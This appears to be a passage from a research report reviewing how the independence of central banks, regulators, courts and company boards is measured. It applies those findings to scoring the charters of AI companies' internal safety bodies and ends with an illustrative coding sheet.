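West Germany scored a perfect 1.00 on the questionnaire, and Ethiopia came last with 0.13. Only two industrial countries, Ireland and Belgium, fell below the median, so the questionnaire separated rich from poor countries in a way the legal index had not. In a regression of inflation on all three measures across 22 countries, the questionnaire (t-statistic −2.97) and turnover (2.22) were significant, but the legal index (0.62) was not.

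But the choice of questions partly explains this success. About 70 per cent of the score concerns the policies a bank follows, such as whether it lends freely or puts price stability first. A government that wanted low inflation could impose those policies on a bank it controlled, and the bank would still score highly. The respondents also knew their countries' inflation records, which may have influenced their answers. Because they came from central banks and were not a random sample, they may have had their own reasons to present their institutions as independent or as victims of politics.

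The three measures are barely correlated. Across all countries, the rank correlation was 0.041 between the legal index and the questionnaire, and 0.068 between the questionnaire and turnover. Cukierman and colleagues took this as a reason to combine the measures, since each might capture a different aspect of independence, but the low correlations could equally mean that some of the measures are mostly noise.

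### When inflation costs governors their jobs

The correlation between turnover and inflation would also appear if inflation led governments to dismiss governors. Cukierman and colleagues took this possibility seriously and estimated how each variable depended on both variables in the previous period, which was roughly a decade earlier. With T for turnover and the subscript −1 for the previous period, they found:

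D = 0.02 + 0.79 D₋₁ + 0.17 T₋₁

T = 0.09 + 0.54 D₋₁ + 0.43 T₋₁

Both cross-effects were statistically significant. According to the second equation, a country whose money lost half its value each year in one decade would have turnover 0.27 higher in the next decade than a country with no inflation, which is enough on its own to exceed the threshold. Cukierman and colleagues described a vicious circle in which inflation damages the bank's standing and authority, and the weakened bank then allows more inflation.

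They still believed that turnover had some effect on inflation. To isolate that effect, they used two-stage least squares, which first predicts turnover from other variables and then tests whether the predicted turnover explains inflation. It did, with a t-statistic of 6.98. But one of those variables was inflation in the previous decade, and the method works only if past inflation affects present inflation through turnover alone. Their own first equation suggests a strong direct effect, with a coefficient of 0.79, so the test is less convincing than the t-statistic implies.

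A larger study also found that central bank governors were more likely to be replaced when inflation was high. In *When is a central bank governor fired?*, Dreher, de Haan and Sturm (2006) collected data on governors' terms in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and estimated the chance that a governor would be replaced. They then repeated the analysis with many combinations of other variables to see which factors still predicted replacement. Replacement was also more likely as more of the current term elapsed, when the political system or regime was unstable, and when there were elections.

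Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) concluded in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?*, a companion paper on the same countries and years, that turnover is a poor indicator of central bank independence. Unlike Cukierman and colleagues, they found that turnover no longer had a significant effect on inflation across countries once they allowed for inflation's effect on turnover. The finding that inflation gets governors replaced is less secure than the finding on instability, because when the three economists looked only at governors replaced before the end of their legal term, they again listed instability and elections as predictors but listed private credit instead of inflation.

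Even if inflation leads to dismissals, they may still be evidence about independence. A government that forces its central bank to print money and then dismisses the governor for rising prices has controlled both the bank's policy and its leadership. Another government may dismiss a governor who had full control of policy and did the job badly, which is ordinary accountability. Both dismissals add equally to the turnover rate. If members of a safety body left after a serious accident, an observer would similarly need to know whether they had been free to prevent it.

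### Long tenures and obedient governors

A long tenure may mean that the government cannot remove the governor, or that it does not want to. Cukierman and colleagues acknowledged that a subservient governor can stay in office for a long time. They thought this was probably the case in countries with exceptionally low turnover, such as Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. If they were right, some of the best scores in their table belonged to banks that were not very independent.

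*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) cites a 2014 study by the political scientist Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik, which found that central bank governors affiliated with the party in power stayed in office longer. Loyalty can therefore lower the turnover rate and make a bank look more independent than it is.

Governments can also weaken a bank without removing anyone. A 2026 policy brief by Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan for SUERF, a European network for research on money and finance, studied what happens when a country's politics becomes more populist. Its subtitle summarises the result as "legal erosion without governor dismissals". In those cases the legal index would have shown a change that the turnover rate did not, which is a good reason to keep both.

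### Why governors leave

One response to these faults is to separate political departures from routine ones. In 2011, Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu singled out governors whom the government removed early or replaced with its own allies. Bolhuis and colleagues report that these politically motivated changes raised inflation, but routine replacements at the end of a term did not. This could explain why the plain turnover rate works so poorly in countries without high inflation, where most departures are probably routine.

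Bolhuis and colleagues took a similar approach to 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They classed a change as routine if it followed clear rules and the news reports contained no sign of government displeasure or political favour. All three researchers independently read the coverage of the rest. They set aside departures over personal scandals and classed the remaining changes as politically motivated.

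Bolhuis and colleagues used news reports as well as term dates to judge whether a change of central bank governor was political. They counted India's 2016 change as political. Raghuram Rajan left at the end of his three-year term, so a count of early exits would have missed his departure. But for two decades every governor had received a two-year extension, and Rajan had come under public attack in the weeks before he left. They treated the resignation of Turkey's governor in 2024 as non-political, because it followed reports that her father had interfered in the bank's operations and because her deputy succeeded her.

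The scandal rule has a weakness, since a government can use or even create a scandal to remove a governor it dislikes. Checking who replaced the governor helps, but the government could promote a compliant deputy.

By this method, 50 of the 132 changes, or 38 per cent, were politically motivated. The share was 48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent in advanced economies. Governors who left in political changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others, so a short tenure is some evidence of a political change. A country's share of political changes had almost no correlation with its score on Romelli's legal index.

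Bolhuis and colleagues compared countries that had a political change of governor with countries that had not, before and after the change was announced, allowing for earlier economic trends. After a political change, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose, but economic growth rose for a time. Where the new governor held unorthodox views, forecasters' long-term inflation expectations rose by about one percentage point over two years, relative to a weighted combination of similar countries. They did not rise when an orthodox governor took over, even if the change was political.

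The contrast between orthodox and unorthodox governors may be partly circular. Bolhuis and colleagues used news from the time to judge whether a change of governor was political, but they judged orthodoxy from articles about the governor's whole term. They may therefore have labeled some governors unorthodox because of the policies that raised inflation expectations. The overall comparison of political and routine changes does not have this problem, though governments that replace governors for political reasons may differ from others in ways the method does not capture.

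### Who comes next

A government that cannot easily dismiss a governor can wait for the term to end and appoint a friend. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, studied this by scoring 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. Each appointment could earn a point on three criteria:

- The governor had no ties to the executive. A tie meant that the governor's last job was in the executive branch, that the governor shared the ruling party's ideology, or that the two had family links.
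- The international press did not describe the appointment as a political attempt to undermine the bank.
- Academic experts on balance considered the governor politically independent at the time of appointment.

The index is the average of the three criteria. For the expert criterion, Ioannidou and colleagues subtracted the number of "no" answers from the number of "yes" answers and divided by all responses, including "I do not know". An appointment passed if the result was above zero. Suppose a finance minister becomes governor, the press calls the move political, and of five experts, three answer "yes", one "no" and one "I do not know". The expert result is (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4, so the appointment passes only that criterion and scores 1/3.

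About 45 per cent of appointees shared the ruling party's ideology, 27 per cent came straight from the executive branch and 3 per cent had family ties. The average score was 0.55. Under a stricter version, which required governors to meet every criterion, only 32 per cent counted as independent.

Ioannidou and colleagues found no relation between their index of political appointments and the legal scores, even for reforms aimed specifically at the appointment and dismissal of governors. Where the central bank had the power to set monetary policy, stronger legal protection for governors was associated with more political appointments. They call this a seesaw effect, in which politicians turn to another means of control when a reform blocks one but leaves the balance of political power unchanged. This effect on appointments was weaker when outsiders were watching, for example while a country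 was trying to join the European Union or receiving support from the International Monetary Fund.

Legal reform may still be worthwhile. Another SUERF policy brief, covering 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, found that reforms increasing independence improved monetary discipline, most of all in democracies, where central banks have to answer to the public. But the seesaw effect suggests that the more power and job security a safety body's members have, the more a company gains by choosing them carefully at the start.

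An increase of one standard deviation in the index of appointees' independence was associated with inflation 0.46 percentage points lower and a 4.1 percentage point lower chance of a sovereign debt crisis during the governor's tenure. Ioannidou and colleagues caution that this may be because governments make more political appointments when inflation and debt are already high. To get closer to cause and effect, they looked at bond returns around each announcement. Appointing someone one standard deviation more independent raised government bond returns by 0.12 per cent over 11 days. The effect is small, but it suggests that investors thought the choice of person mattered.

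The expert survey is vulnerable to hindsight bias. Ioannidou and colleagues sent it in February 2020 and asked about appointments as far back as 1985. An expert who watched a governor give in to the government for years may struggle to remember how the appointment looked at the time. The same experts also judged how the governors later behaved, which would make the two sets of answers agree more than they should. The biographical criterion avoids this problem because career histories do not change with hindsight.

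Biographies are limited in a different way, because a governor close to one government may be independent of the next. Yannis Stournaras had been finance minister in the government that appointed him governor of the Bank of Greece in 2014, so he had a clear tie to it. Prosecutors later brought a case against his wife that many observers saw as pressure on him to resign, though courts eventually found her not guilty. A coder therefore has to record whom a governor has ties to and update this when the people in power change.

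### Measuring the pressure itself

Other researchers have tried to observe political pressure directly, even when no one loses a job. The economist Carola Binder used market intelligence reports to track pressure on 118 central banks in the 2010s. Bolhuis and colleagues report her finding that increases in pressure were associated with higher and more persistent inflation.

Binder's approach can detect a threat that a governor survives, which a count of departures cannot. But reported pressure measures what politicians do, and a bank may resist that pressure. An obedient bank may face little pressure because the government already gets what it wants. The reports also miss anything said in private.

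Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, tried to measure private contact between US presidents and Fed officials using archival records of their meetings and calls from 1933 to 2016. Ioannidou and colleagues cite his finding that 92 per cent of the presidents' meetings with Fed officials were with the chair, which supports the common practice of studying only a central bank's governor.

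Presidents and central bankers have legitimate reasons to talk, so a meeting isn't necessarily an attempt to apply pressure. Historical records confirm that President Richard Nixon pushed Burns to lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Drechsel used that episode to separate pressure from ordinary contact in a statistical model of the economy, and found that pressure to ease policy raised prices strongly and persistently without improving real economic activity.

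The method relies heavily on one president and one chair, and it would be hard to repeat for a body whose records are closed. But the Nixon episode is a good example of what turnover does not measure. Burns stayed in office throughout, so the turnover count for those years shows nothing unusual.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

The Fed came under open political attack in 2025 while the law protecting it stayed the same. President Donald Trump had repeatedly threatened in 2018 to fire its chair, Jerome Powell, whom he had appointed. In his second term he resumed the attacks and demanded much lower interest rates. By 12 February 2026, Job-Bazille was describing the Fed as "in the throes of an institutional crisis" in *Central banks must be neither under control nor out of control* (2026).

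The standard measures barely reflect any of this. From the start of 1990 to the end of 2025, three chairs left office (Alan Greenspan, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen), so turnover was 3/36, or 0.08, far below the threshold. The presidency changed hands six times in that period, and no change was followed by a new Fed chair within six months, including in 2025, when Powell stayed in office. The Fed's political vulnerability was therefore zero.

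Looking at the whole board, not just the chair, reveals more political pressure. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The Federal Reserve Act lets a president remove a governor only "for cause". Cook sued, and lower courts kept her in office through the Supreme Court hearing in January 2026. A measure of pressure would record this as one of the most serious challenges in the Fed's history, but a turnover count would miss it because Cook had not left.

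The case also shows that legal scores can miss changes in how well governors are protected. The statute does not define "cause", so the courts have to decide how much protection it gives. If they accepted almost any accusation as cause, the governors' position would be greatly weakened, but a coder who looked only at the text would give the law the same score as before. Eijffinger and de Haan, in a recent update of their work on central bank independence, quote Rogoff's warning that "the letter of the law has little meaning if political support is lacking".

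When another governor, Adriana Kugler, resigned in August 2025, Trump filled her seat with Stephen Miran, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Miran initially took unpaid leave from that post instead of resigning, so he had a clear employment tie to the executive under Ioannidou and colleagues' criteria. In January 2026, Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about building renovations. He called this a consequence of setting interest rates without following the president's preferences. As with the prosecution of Stournaras's wife, an observer has to judge whether the legal case is a pretext.

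Interest rates alone do not show whether the pressure worked. The Fed cut rates three times in late 2025, as Trump wanted, but by much less than he had demanded. The cuts may have been a response to a weakening job market, a concession to Trump, or both. Cook's continued presence and the small size of the cuts suggest that the Fed kept a good deal of its independence up to that point. But Powell's term as chair ran only until May 2026, and in January Trump announced that he would nominate Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to succeed him. A turnover count would treat such a succession as an ordinary departure at the end of a term, even though Trump had spent years trying to replace Powell with someone who would cut rates faster.

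## Evidence from regulators, courts and company boards

Regulators, courts and company boards also have to withstand pressure from powerful people, and researchers have compared these bodies' protections on paper with their treatment in practice. Much of this work covers bodies with several members, which the central bank studies mostly left out. Of the three, company boards are the most similar to an AI company's safety body.

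### How regulators score on paper

Many European governments have handed the regulation of electricity, telecommunications, medicines and food to agencies outside their ministries. In *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi (2002) adapted the CWN index to measure how independent the law makes these agencies. His index has 21 questions in five groups, covering the agency's head, the other board members, relations with government and parliament, finances and organisation, and regulatory powers. He averaged the answers within each group and then averaged the groups. Unlike the CWN index, his index scores whether members can be reappointed. A non-renewable term scores 1, a term renewable once scores 0.5, and a term renewable more than once scores 0, because a member who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever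 grants it.

In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) applied the index to 106 regulators in 17 countries. About a fifth scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating itself, and the highest score was 0.83. Regulators of utilities scored about twice as high on average as regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. There were exceptions, such as Sweden's medicines regulator (0.69), which scored higher than Spain's electricity regulator (0.44). Gilardi argued that governments give up control mainly where they need investors to believe their promises, a need that is weaker when the aim is to protect consumers. If companies behave like governments, they will give a safety body real independence mostly when someone whose money or cooperation they need insists on it.

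### Letting the data choose the weights

The political scientists Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop objected that Gilardi's index mixes an agency's powers with its independence, and that its weights are arbitrary. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, estimated the weights with item response theory, a method that examiners use to learn which questions best separate strong students from weak ones. For each agency and each legal provision, the model assumes a hidden response:

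x* = α + βθ + ε

Here θ is the agency's formal independence, α reflects how common generous answers to the question are, and ε is random error. The discrimination parameter, β, measures how closely answers to that question follow overall formal independence. The model estimates the cut-off points on x* between one answer and the next, so a step from a five-year to a six-year term need not count as much as a step from four to five.

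The data came from a survey of 175 agencies worldwide. The questionnaire referred to "governance" and never to independence, to discourage flattering answers. Hanretty and Koop checked the answers of 20 European competition authorities against their statutes and found good agreement (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

Hanretty and Koop dropped four questions whose β was negative or close to zero: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the agency must report to the legislature, and whether it has exclusive powers in its field. The most informative question was the length of board members' terms. They also found that a law with no clause on dismissal can go with more formal independence than a law with a weak clause. Earlier indices scored the lack of a clause inconsistently, with a 1 in the CWN index and 0.33 in Gilardi's. Hanretty and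 Koop suggested treating it as missing information.

Appointment rules may matter more than Hanretty and Koop's result suggests, because their model detects which provisions tend to occur together in statutes. A provision that legislators include haphazardly will have a low β even if it matters a great deal once the agency is running. Hanretty and Koop said that appointment rules might affect actual independence, and Ioannidou and colleagues found political appointments at central banks, which is a good reason to keep asking who chooses the members.

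### Does the law predict what happens to regulators?

The political scientist Martino Maggetti compared the legal and actual independence of 16 Western European regulatory agencies. His measure of actual independence covered how often people moved between the agency and politics, how often the agency and politicians were in contact, whether appointments were partisan, and who influenced the budget. He used similar indicators for the agency's relations with the companies it regulated.

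Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, used fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each agency a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in a category such as "formally independent". In broad terms, formal independence is sufficient for actual independence if no agency scores higher on paper than in practice, and necessary if none scores higher in practice than on paper. Maggetti found that it was neither. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, give examples of both kinds of mismatch. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, and Sweden's competition authority seemed more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications agency had strong statutes and little independence from politicians. Across the 16 agencies, they estimated:

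Actual independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

By this equation, an agency with a formal score of 0.7 would score only 0.11 higher in practice than one with a formal score of 0.4. Formal scores explained about 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence. But the slope's standard error was 0.43, so the true slope could plausibly be negative or greater than 1, and a strong relationship remains possible. Hanretty and Koop's revised index had a slightly higher correlation with actual independence than Gilardi's (0.34 against 0.23), but neither correlation was statistically significant.

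Gilardi and Maggetti also report that, among the 16 agencies, those that were not very independent of politicians tended to be very independent of the industry they regulated. A safety body may likewise resist investors because it depends on the founders, so a single score for its independence could be misleading.

In a larger study, *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) found that the law had a modest effect on actual independence. They collected the dates in office of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. To measure actual independence, they combined turnover rate and political vulnerability, two measures from the central bank literature. Its simple correlation with formal independence was 0.03, which is close to zero. A link appeared once they accounted for the rule of law and the number of veto players, the parties or institutions whose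 agreement a government needs before it can act.

This reversal is plausible because Gilardi had found that governments with few veto players wrote stronger statutes, and such governments can also punish an agency more easily. In a simple comparison, the effects of strong statutes and weak political constraints would cancel out.

After these adjustments, raising formal independence by one standard deviation raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The same change in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had about twice the effect. Hanretty and Koop calculated that for Greece's financial markets regulator to be as independent as BaFin, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator one of the three strongest statutes in the sample. The finding on formal independence is somewhat fragile,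 because it lost statistical significance when the researchers counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six.

Clear dismissals were rare. In most of the political cases identified, the government declined to reappoint a chief executive whose term had ended. Portugal's government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, the head of its competition authority, after he had argued with ministers over his measures against former state-owned utilities. A rule against dismissal would not have helped him, but a single long term might have removed the threat of not being reappointed.

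It is unclear whether agencies become more independent with age. Gilardi and Maggetti report that older agencies had more independence from politicians, but age did not predict independence among the 87 agencies Hanretty and Koop studied. So there is no strong reason to assume a young safety body will grow more independent if left alone.

### Courts

The economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt built paired indices for each country's highest court, one for the law and one for practice. The de jure index has 12 variables, including who appoints the judges, whether they can serve again, who sets their pay and how hard the constitution is to amend. The de facto index has eight:

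- the average time judges actually serve
- whether that time matches the law
- whether any judge has lost office early
- whether the number of judges has changed
- whether judges' pay has kept up with inflation
- whether the court's budget has kept up
- whether the court's legal framework has changed
- whether other branches of government carry out its rulings

Each variable ranges from 0 to 1. An average service of 20 years or more scores 1, and each year below 20 lowers the score by 0.05, so an average of 12 years scores 0.6. Experts in each country supplied the facts. The index is the average of the variables with data.

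Hayo and Voigt (2003), in *Explaining de facto judicial independence*, found a correlation of only 0.22 between the indices of legal and actual judicial independence across 80 countries. The law alone would therefore explain about 5 per cent of the variation in practice, much as in Maggetti's small sample of regulators. Legal independence still helped to predict actual independence when Hayo and Voigt included other factors. Public confidence in the legal system, income per person, political instability and having a parliamentary rather than a presidential system also mattered.

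A decade later, Voigt, Gutmann and Feld (2014) repeated the exercise with newer data in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* and found that the correlation between de jure and de facto independence had fallen to −0.01 across 114 countries. Measurement error may account for part of this. The old and new de jure scores had a correlation of just 0.47 with each other, and the old and new de facto scores 0.35. If no country had really changed and all of these differences were error, even a perfect link between law and practice would appear as a correlation of about 0.41 (the square root of 0.47 × 0.35). Error could therefore weaken a strong relationship considerably, though it would not normally reduce it to zero. Voigt and colleagues also mention an exception to the pattern, an earlier study by Voigt of competition agencies in which law and practice did not diverge much.

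Feld and Voigt (2003), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence*, found that economic growth was linked to de facto independence but not to de jure independence. The updated study had the same result. A country that moved from the lowest to the highest possible de facto score would be expected to grow 1.3 percentage points faster each year, and a rise of one standard deviation was associated with growth 0.3 points faster. But two of the eight de facto variables are judges' pay and court budgets, which are easier to maintain in a growing economy, so growth could raise the score. Voigt and colleagues also concede that a court full of obedient judges could score highly. Turnover has the same weakness as a measure of central bank independence.

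Adding up legal provisions may hide their effect. Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, tested protections in combination and found that only the rules on selecting and removing judges improved independence in practice. These rules worked together, and their effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where there were checks on the executive. This makes sense, because a politician can undermine independence either by picking a loyal judge or by removing one who was carefully selected. The finding also supports composite tests like those in the IMF index.

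### What stock exchanges mean by "independent"

Companies listed on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange must normally have a majority of independent directors. (The exchanges exempt controlled companies, where one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, and this exemption matters for Anthropic.) Under Nasdaq's rule, the board decides whether a director has any relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. Some ties disqualify a director automatically, including when the director:

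- has worked for the company in the past three years
- has received more than $120,000 from it in any 12 months of that period, apart from fees for board service
- has a close relative who was one of its executive officers in that period
- runs or controls a business that paid or received more than $200,000 or 5 per cent of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater, in dealings with the company

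The New York Stock Exchange has similar tests but sets the limit on business dealings at $1 million or 2 per cent of the other firm's revenue, whichever is greater.

These rules are fairly easy to check, but they mostly cover jobs, money and family. A director can pass every test and still be the chief executive's old friend, owe the seat to the chief executive, or hope for paid work later. The board also makes the final judgement, and its members have to work with the person they are judging.

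Neither exchange treats share ownership alone as a bar to independence, because the rules are meant to ensure independence from management. A venture capitalist with a large stake can therefore be an independent director. This is sensible if the board's job is to protect shareholders from wasteful managers, but for a safety body it overlooks one of the main sources of pressure, since investors may want an early release as much as managers do.

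### Directors who owe the chief executive

In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), the finance researchers Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen tested whether it matters if directors join before or after the chief executive takes office. They defined co-option as the share of directors appointed afterward. They also calculated the share who had joined before and were independent by the usual rules.

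Suppose a board has nine directors, seven of whom are independent under the exchange's rules. Five of those seven joined after the chief executive, as did one company insider. Conventional independence is 7/9, or 78 per cent. Co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive, is 6/9, or 67 per cent. Only two of the nine, or 22 per cent, are independent and joined before the chief executive.

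In large US companies, Coles, Daniel and Naveen found that boards with more co-opted directors, meaning those appointed after the chief executive took office, were less likely to replace the chief executive for poor performance. These boards also paid the chief executive more, without tying the pay more closely to results. The share of independent directors who predated the chief executive predicted the board's behaviour better than the conventional share of independent directors did. Cause and effect are hard to separate because successful chief executives stay longer, appoint more of the board and give it less reason to be strict.

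In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied personal ties between directors and chief executives at the 100 largest US companies by revenue between 1996 and 2005. These ties included having the same university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry, or a friend in common. By the conventional definition, 87 per cent of boards were independent, but only 62 per cent were also socially independent, so more than a quarter of the conventionally independent boards failed the stricter test. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, linked pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to replace a chief executive who performed badly.

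A shared home region is weak evidence of friendship, and well-connected executives may command higher pay for other reasons. *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate, 2012) partly addresses this problem by using board changes caused by directors' deaths and retirements, which have less to do with the company's prospects. It found that ties between directors and the chief executive reduced the company's value, especially where other checks on management were weak. Co-option also seems to matter within committees. *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees* (Cassell, Myers and colleagues, 2018) found that companies whose audit committees had more co-opted members were more likely to misstate their accounts.

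Distance from management also has drawbacks. In a 2015 study of mergers, Breno Schmidt found that investors reacted better to deals by companies with friendly boards when the board's advice was likely to be valuable, and worse when the main need was for monitoring. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas (2010) studied companies that had to add outside directors under new rules, and found that performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where this was difficult. AI development is probably difficult for outsiders to learn about, so those on a safety body may need their own staff and access to test results before their independence is of much use.

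### What carries over to a private firm

The research on boards gives the most direct guidance, because it concerns small groups that oversee managers inside companies. An assessment of a safety body should record who chose each member, when, and what personal or financial ties the member has to managers and investors. Co-option, the share of members who joined after the chief executive, needs adjusting before it is used, because at a company whose founder is still chief executive it would be 100 per cent however independent the members were. Whether the chief executive could choose or block members is a more useful measure.

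The findings on renewal and removal should also apply to safety bodies, since whoever can remove or reappoint someone has leverage over them in any organisation. The finding on the rule of law is harder to apply, because a regulator can often ask a court to enforce its statute, while a safety body's protection depends on whether its members or anyone else can enforce its charter and would dare to.

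There are too few comparable AI safety bodies to use these statistical methods. Hanretty and Koop needed 175 agencies to estimate their weights and 87 to detect a modest effect of the law. With only two safety bodies, the correlation between formal and actual independence would be exactly 1 or −1 regardless of the true relationship, unless the two tied on one of the scores. Researchers could add other companies' boards and committees, but their powers differ so much that they would be hard to compare. For now, the weights have to come from argument and from evidence about other institutions.

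Researchers also lack an agreed outcome to test a score against. Central banks can be judged on inflation, but regulators have no equivalent measure because their goals are often vague and conflicting. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports that the independence of competition agencies had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation, though neither measures their work very directly. Gilardi and Maggetti point to Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent on paper and in practice but was still blamed for failing to prevent the financial crisis. Serious AI accidents may be rare, and a company can avoid them through luck or through caution unrelated to its safety body.

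Studies of boards partly avoid this problem by testing whether poor performance makes a board more likely to replace the chief executive. The equivalent for a safety body would be whether worse test results make a delay or a restriction more likely. This would be a better measure than counting vetoes, but outsiders could use it only if they knew the test results and the body's decisions.

Secrecy affects the legal score as well. Statutes are public, but a company may publish only a summary of a trust agreement or committee charter. If the summary does not mention dismissal, the full document may protect members from it, leave them exposed or not address it. Scoring undisclosed provisions as 0 would confuse secrecy with weakness, and leaving them out would let a company improve its score by publishing only its best clauses. Reporting the score as a range shows this uncertainty. If a charter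 has ten equally weighted provisions, of which five are favourable, two unfavourable and three unknown, its score lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The width of the range measures how much of the charter the company has kept secret.

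## Which charter features to score in a company safety body

No one appears to have published an index of the legal independence of AI companies' safety bodies. Several ratings touch on the subject, but none covers most of the questions that researchers have learned to ask about central banks, regulators and courts.

### What existing ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The governance domain has four indicators, and three of them concern whistleblowing. The fourth, "Company Structure & Mandate", measures whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit. It covers safety bodies along with ownership and directors' duties. Anthropic received a B for the whole domain, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, and four companies failed.

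The Institute let its expert reviewers weight the indicators as they liked and then averaged their grades, so a reader can't tell how much of Anthropic's B reflects the Long-Term Benefit Trust and how much reflects its whistleblowing policy. The 2026 edition also reused the 2025 description of the Trust, in which it would gain the power to choose a majority of the board in the future, although Anthropic had already announced that the Trust's appointees made up a majority.

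The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), an earlier scoresheet with fixed weights, comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. Its two relevant criteria are whether a board committee oversees all decisions involving risk and whether any governing body outside the board does. Each makes up only 2.5 per cent of a company's overall score, and neither, as worded, covers who can dismiss the body's members or abolish it.

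AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Stein-Perlman (2025), compared public information about companies with a list of actions they could take to improve safety. By one reader's count, half of the points in the internal governance category of its first version, from 2024, went to whistleblower policies and to avoiding non-disparagement agreements, which stop former staff from criticising a company.

The nearest thing to an independence index comes from Failure First, a research project that scored 17 organisations on seven criteria, including revenue, governance, audits and incident reporting. Out of a maximum of 21 points, AI developers scored between 1 and 4, and the project gave itself the highest score, 9. One assessor produced all the scores. Each criterion was rated "absent", "partial", "self-reported" or "verified", a scale that mixes the strength of a safeguard with the quality of the evidence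 for it.

Failure First also scored each organisation's authority to halt a deployment on safety grounds, and Anthropic came first with 2.33 out of 3. The main evidence was its refusal in February 2026 to drop contract terms that barred the US Defense Department from using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company was resisting a customer, so its refusal is little evidence of whether the Trust can resist the company.

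### A coding sheet

The illustrative sheet below has 11 features. Its cut-offs are judgement calls, and no one has tested whether two coders would give the same scores or whether those scores predict how a body behaves. Each feature has only three possible scores, which should reduce disagreements between coders but makes 0.5 a broad category.

A coder should score the charter's features separately for each principal. For example, if investors appoint all the members, the body may score 1 for independence from management and 0 for independence from investors.

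| Feature and question | Scores 1 | Scores 0.5 | Scores 0 | Central bank ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment: who chooses members? | The body itself or an outsider | The principal and someone else must agree | The principal alone | Who appoints the governor (CWN) |
| Terms: how long do members serve, and who can renew them? | One term of five years or more, with no renewal | A shorter fixed term, or renewal by someone other than the principal | The principal decides on renewal, or there is no fixed term | Governor's term (CWN), which ignores renewal |
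| Removal: who can remove a member, and why? | Someone other than the principal, for serious misconduct or incapacity | The principal for listed causes, or someone else at will | The principal at will | Dismissal (CWN) |
| Interests: may members have a stake in the company or other paid work from it? | No, during the term and for a set time afterwards | Not during the term, or only with disclosure and recusal | No rule | Other government posts (CWN) |
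| Scope: which decisions does the body cover? | Training, internal use and release of advanced models | Some of these | Only what the principal refers to it | Who formulates policy (CWN), loosely |
| Force: what can it do if it objects? | Block the decision | Delay it, or replace the directors who made it | Advise | Final word in a conflict (CWN) |
| Information: what can it see? | Any record or test result, and it may question any employee | Specified reports | What the principal chooses to show it | None |
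| Resources: who controls its budget, staff and lawyers? | The body controls all three | The body controls some of them | The principal | Bank's own finances (later indices) |
| Amendment: who can change or abolish the body? | Nobody, without the body's consent | Someone else, or the principal with outside agreement or long public notice | The principal alone, by an ordinary decision | None in CWN |
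| Enforcement: who can sue to uphold its rights? | The body and at least one outsider | One of them | Nobody, or only the principal | None |
| Publication: are the governing documents public? | In full, including amendments | In summary or with cuts | No | None, since statutes are public |

A clause can score well on any of these features and still give little protection.

### Members and their seats

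The CWN index of Cukierman and colleagues scores appointments 1 if a central bank's own board chooses the governor and 0 if one or two members of the executive branch do. A safety body that chooses its own new members would also score 1. But if the founders chose the original members, those members may keep choosing people the founders like. The right to choose also gives the body little independence if management draws up the shortlist.

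Long terms protect members best when they end at different times. Caputo (2024) notes in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that the staggered 14-year terms of the Federal Reserve's governors stop any one president from remaking its leadership. If the members of a safety body served six-year terms that all ended on the same day, the principal might be able to replace them all at once. A company could also leave seats empty or add new ones, so a coder should check who sets the number of seats.

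Protection from removal except "for cause" depends on who decides what counts as cause, as Lisa Cook's case at the Federal Reserve showed. Members of a board committee are also vulnerable if only directors can sit on it, because whoever can remove a director can then remove a committee member without changing the committee's own rules. The coder therefore has to read the company's bylaws as well as the committee's charter.

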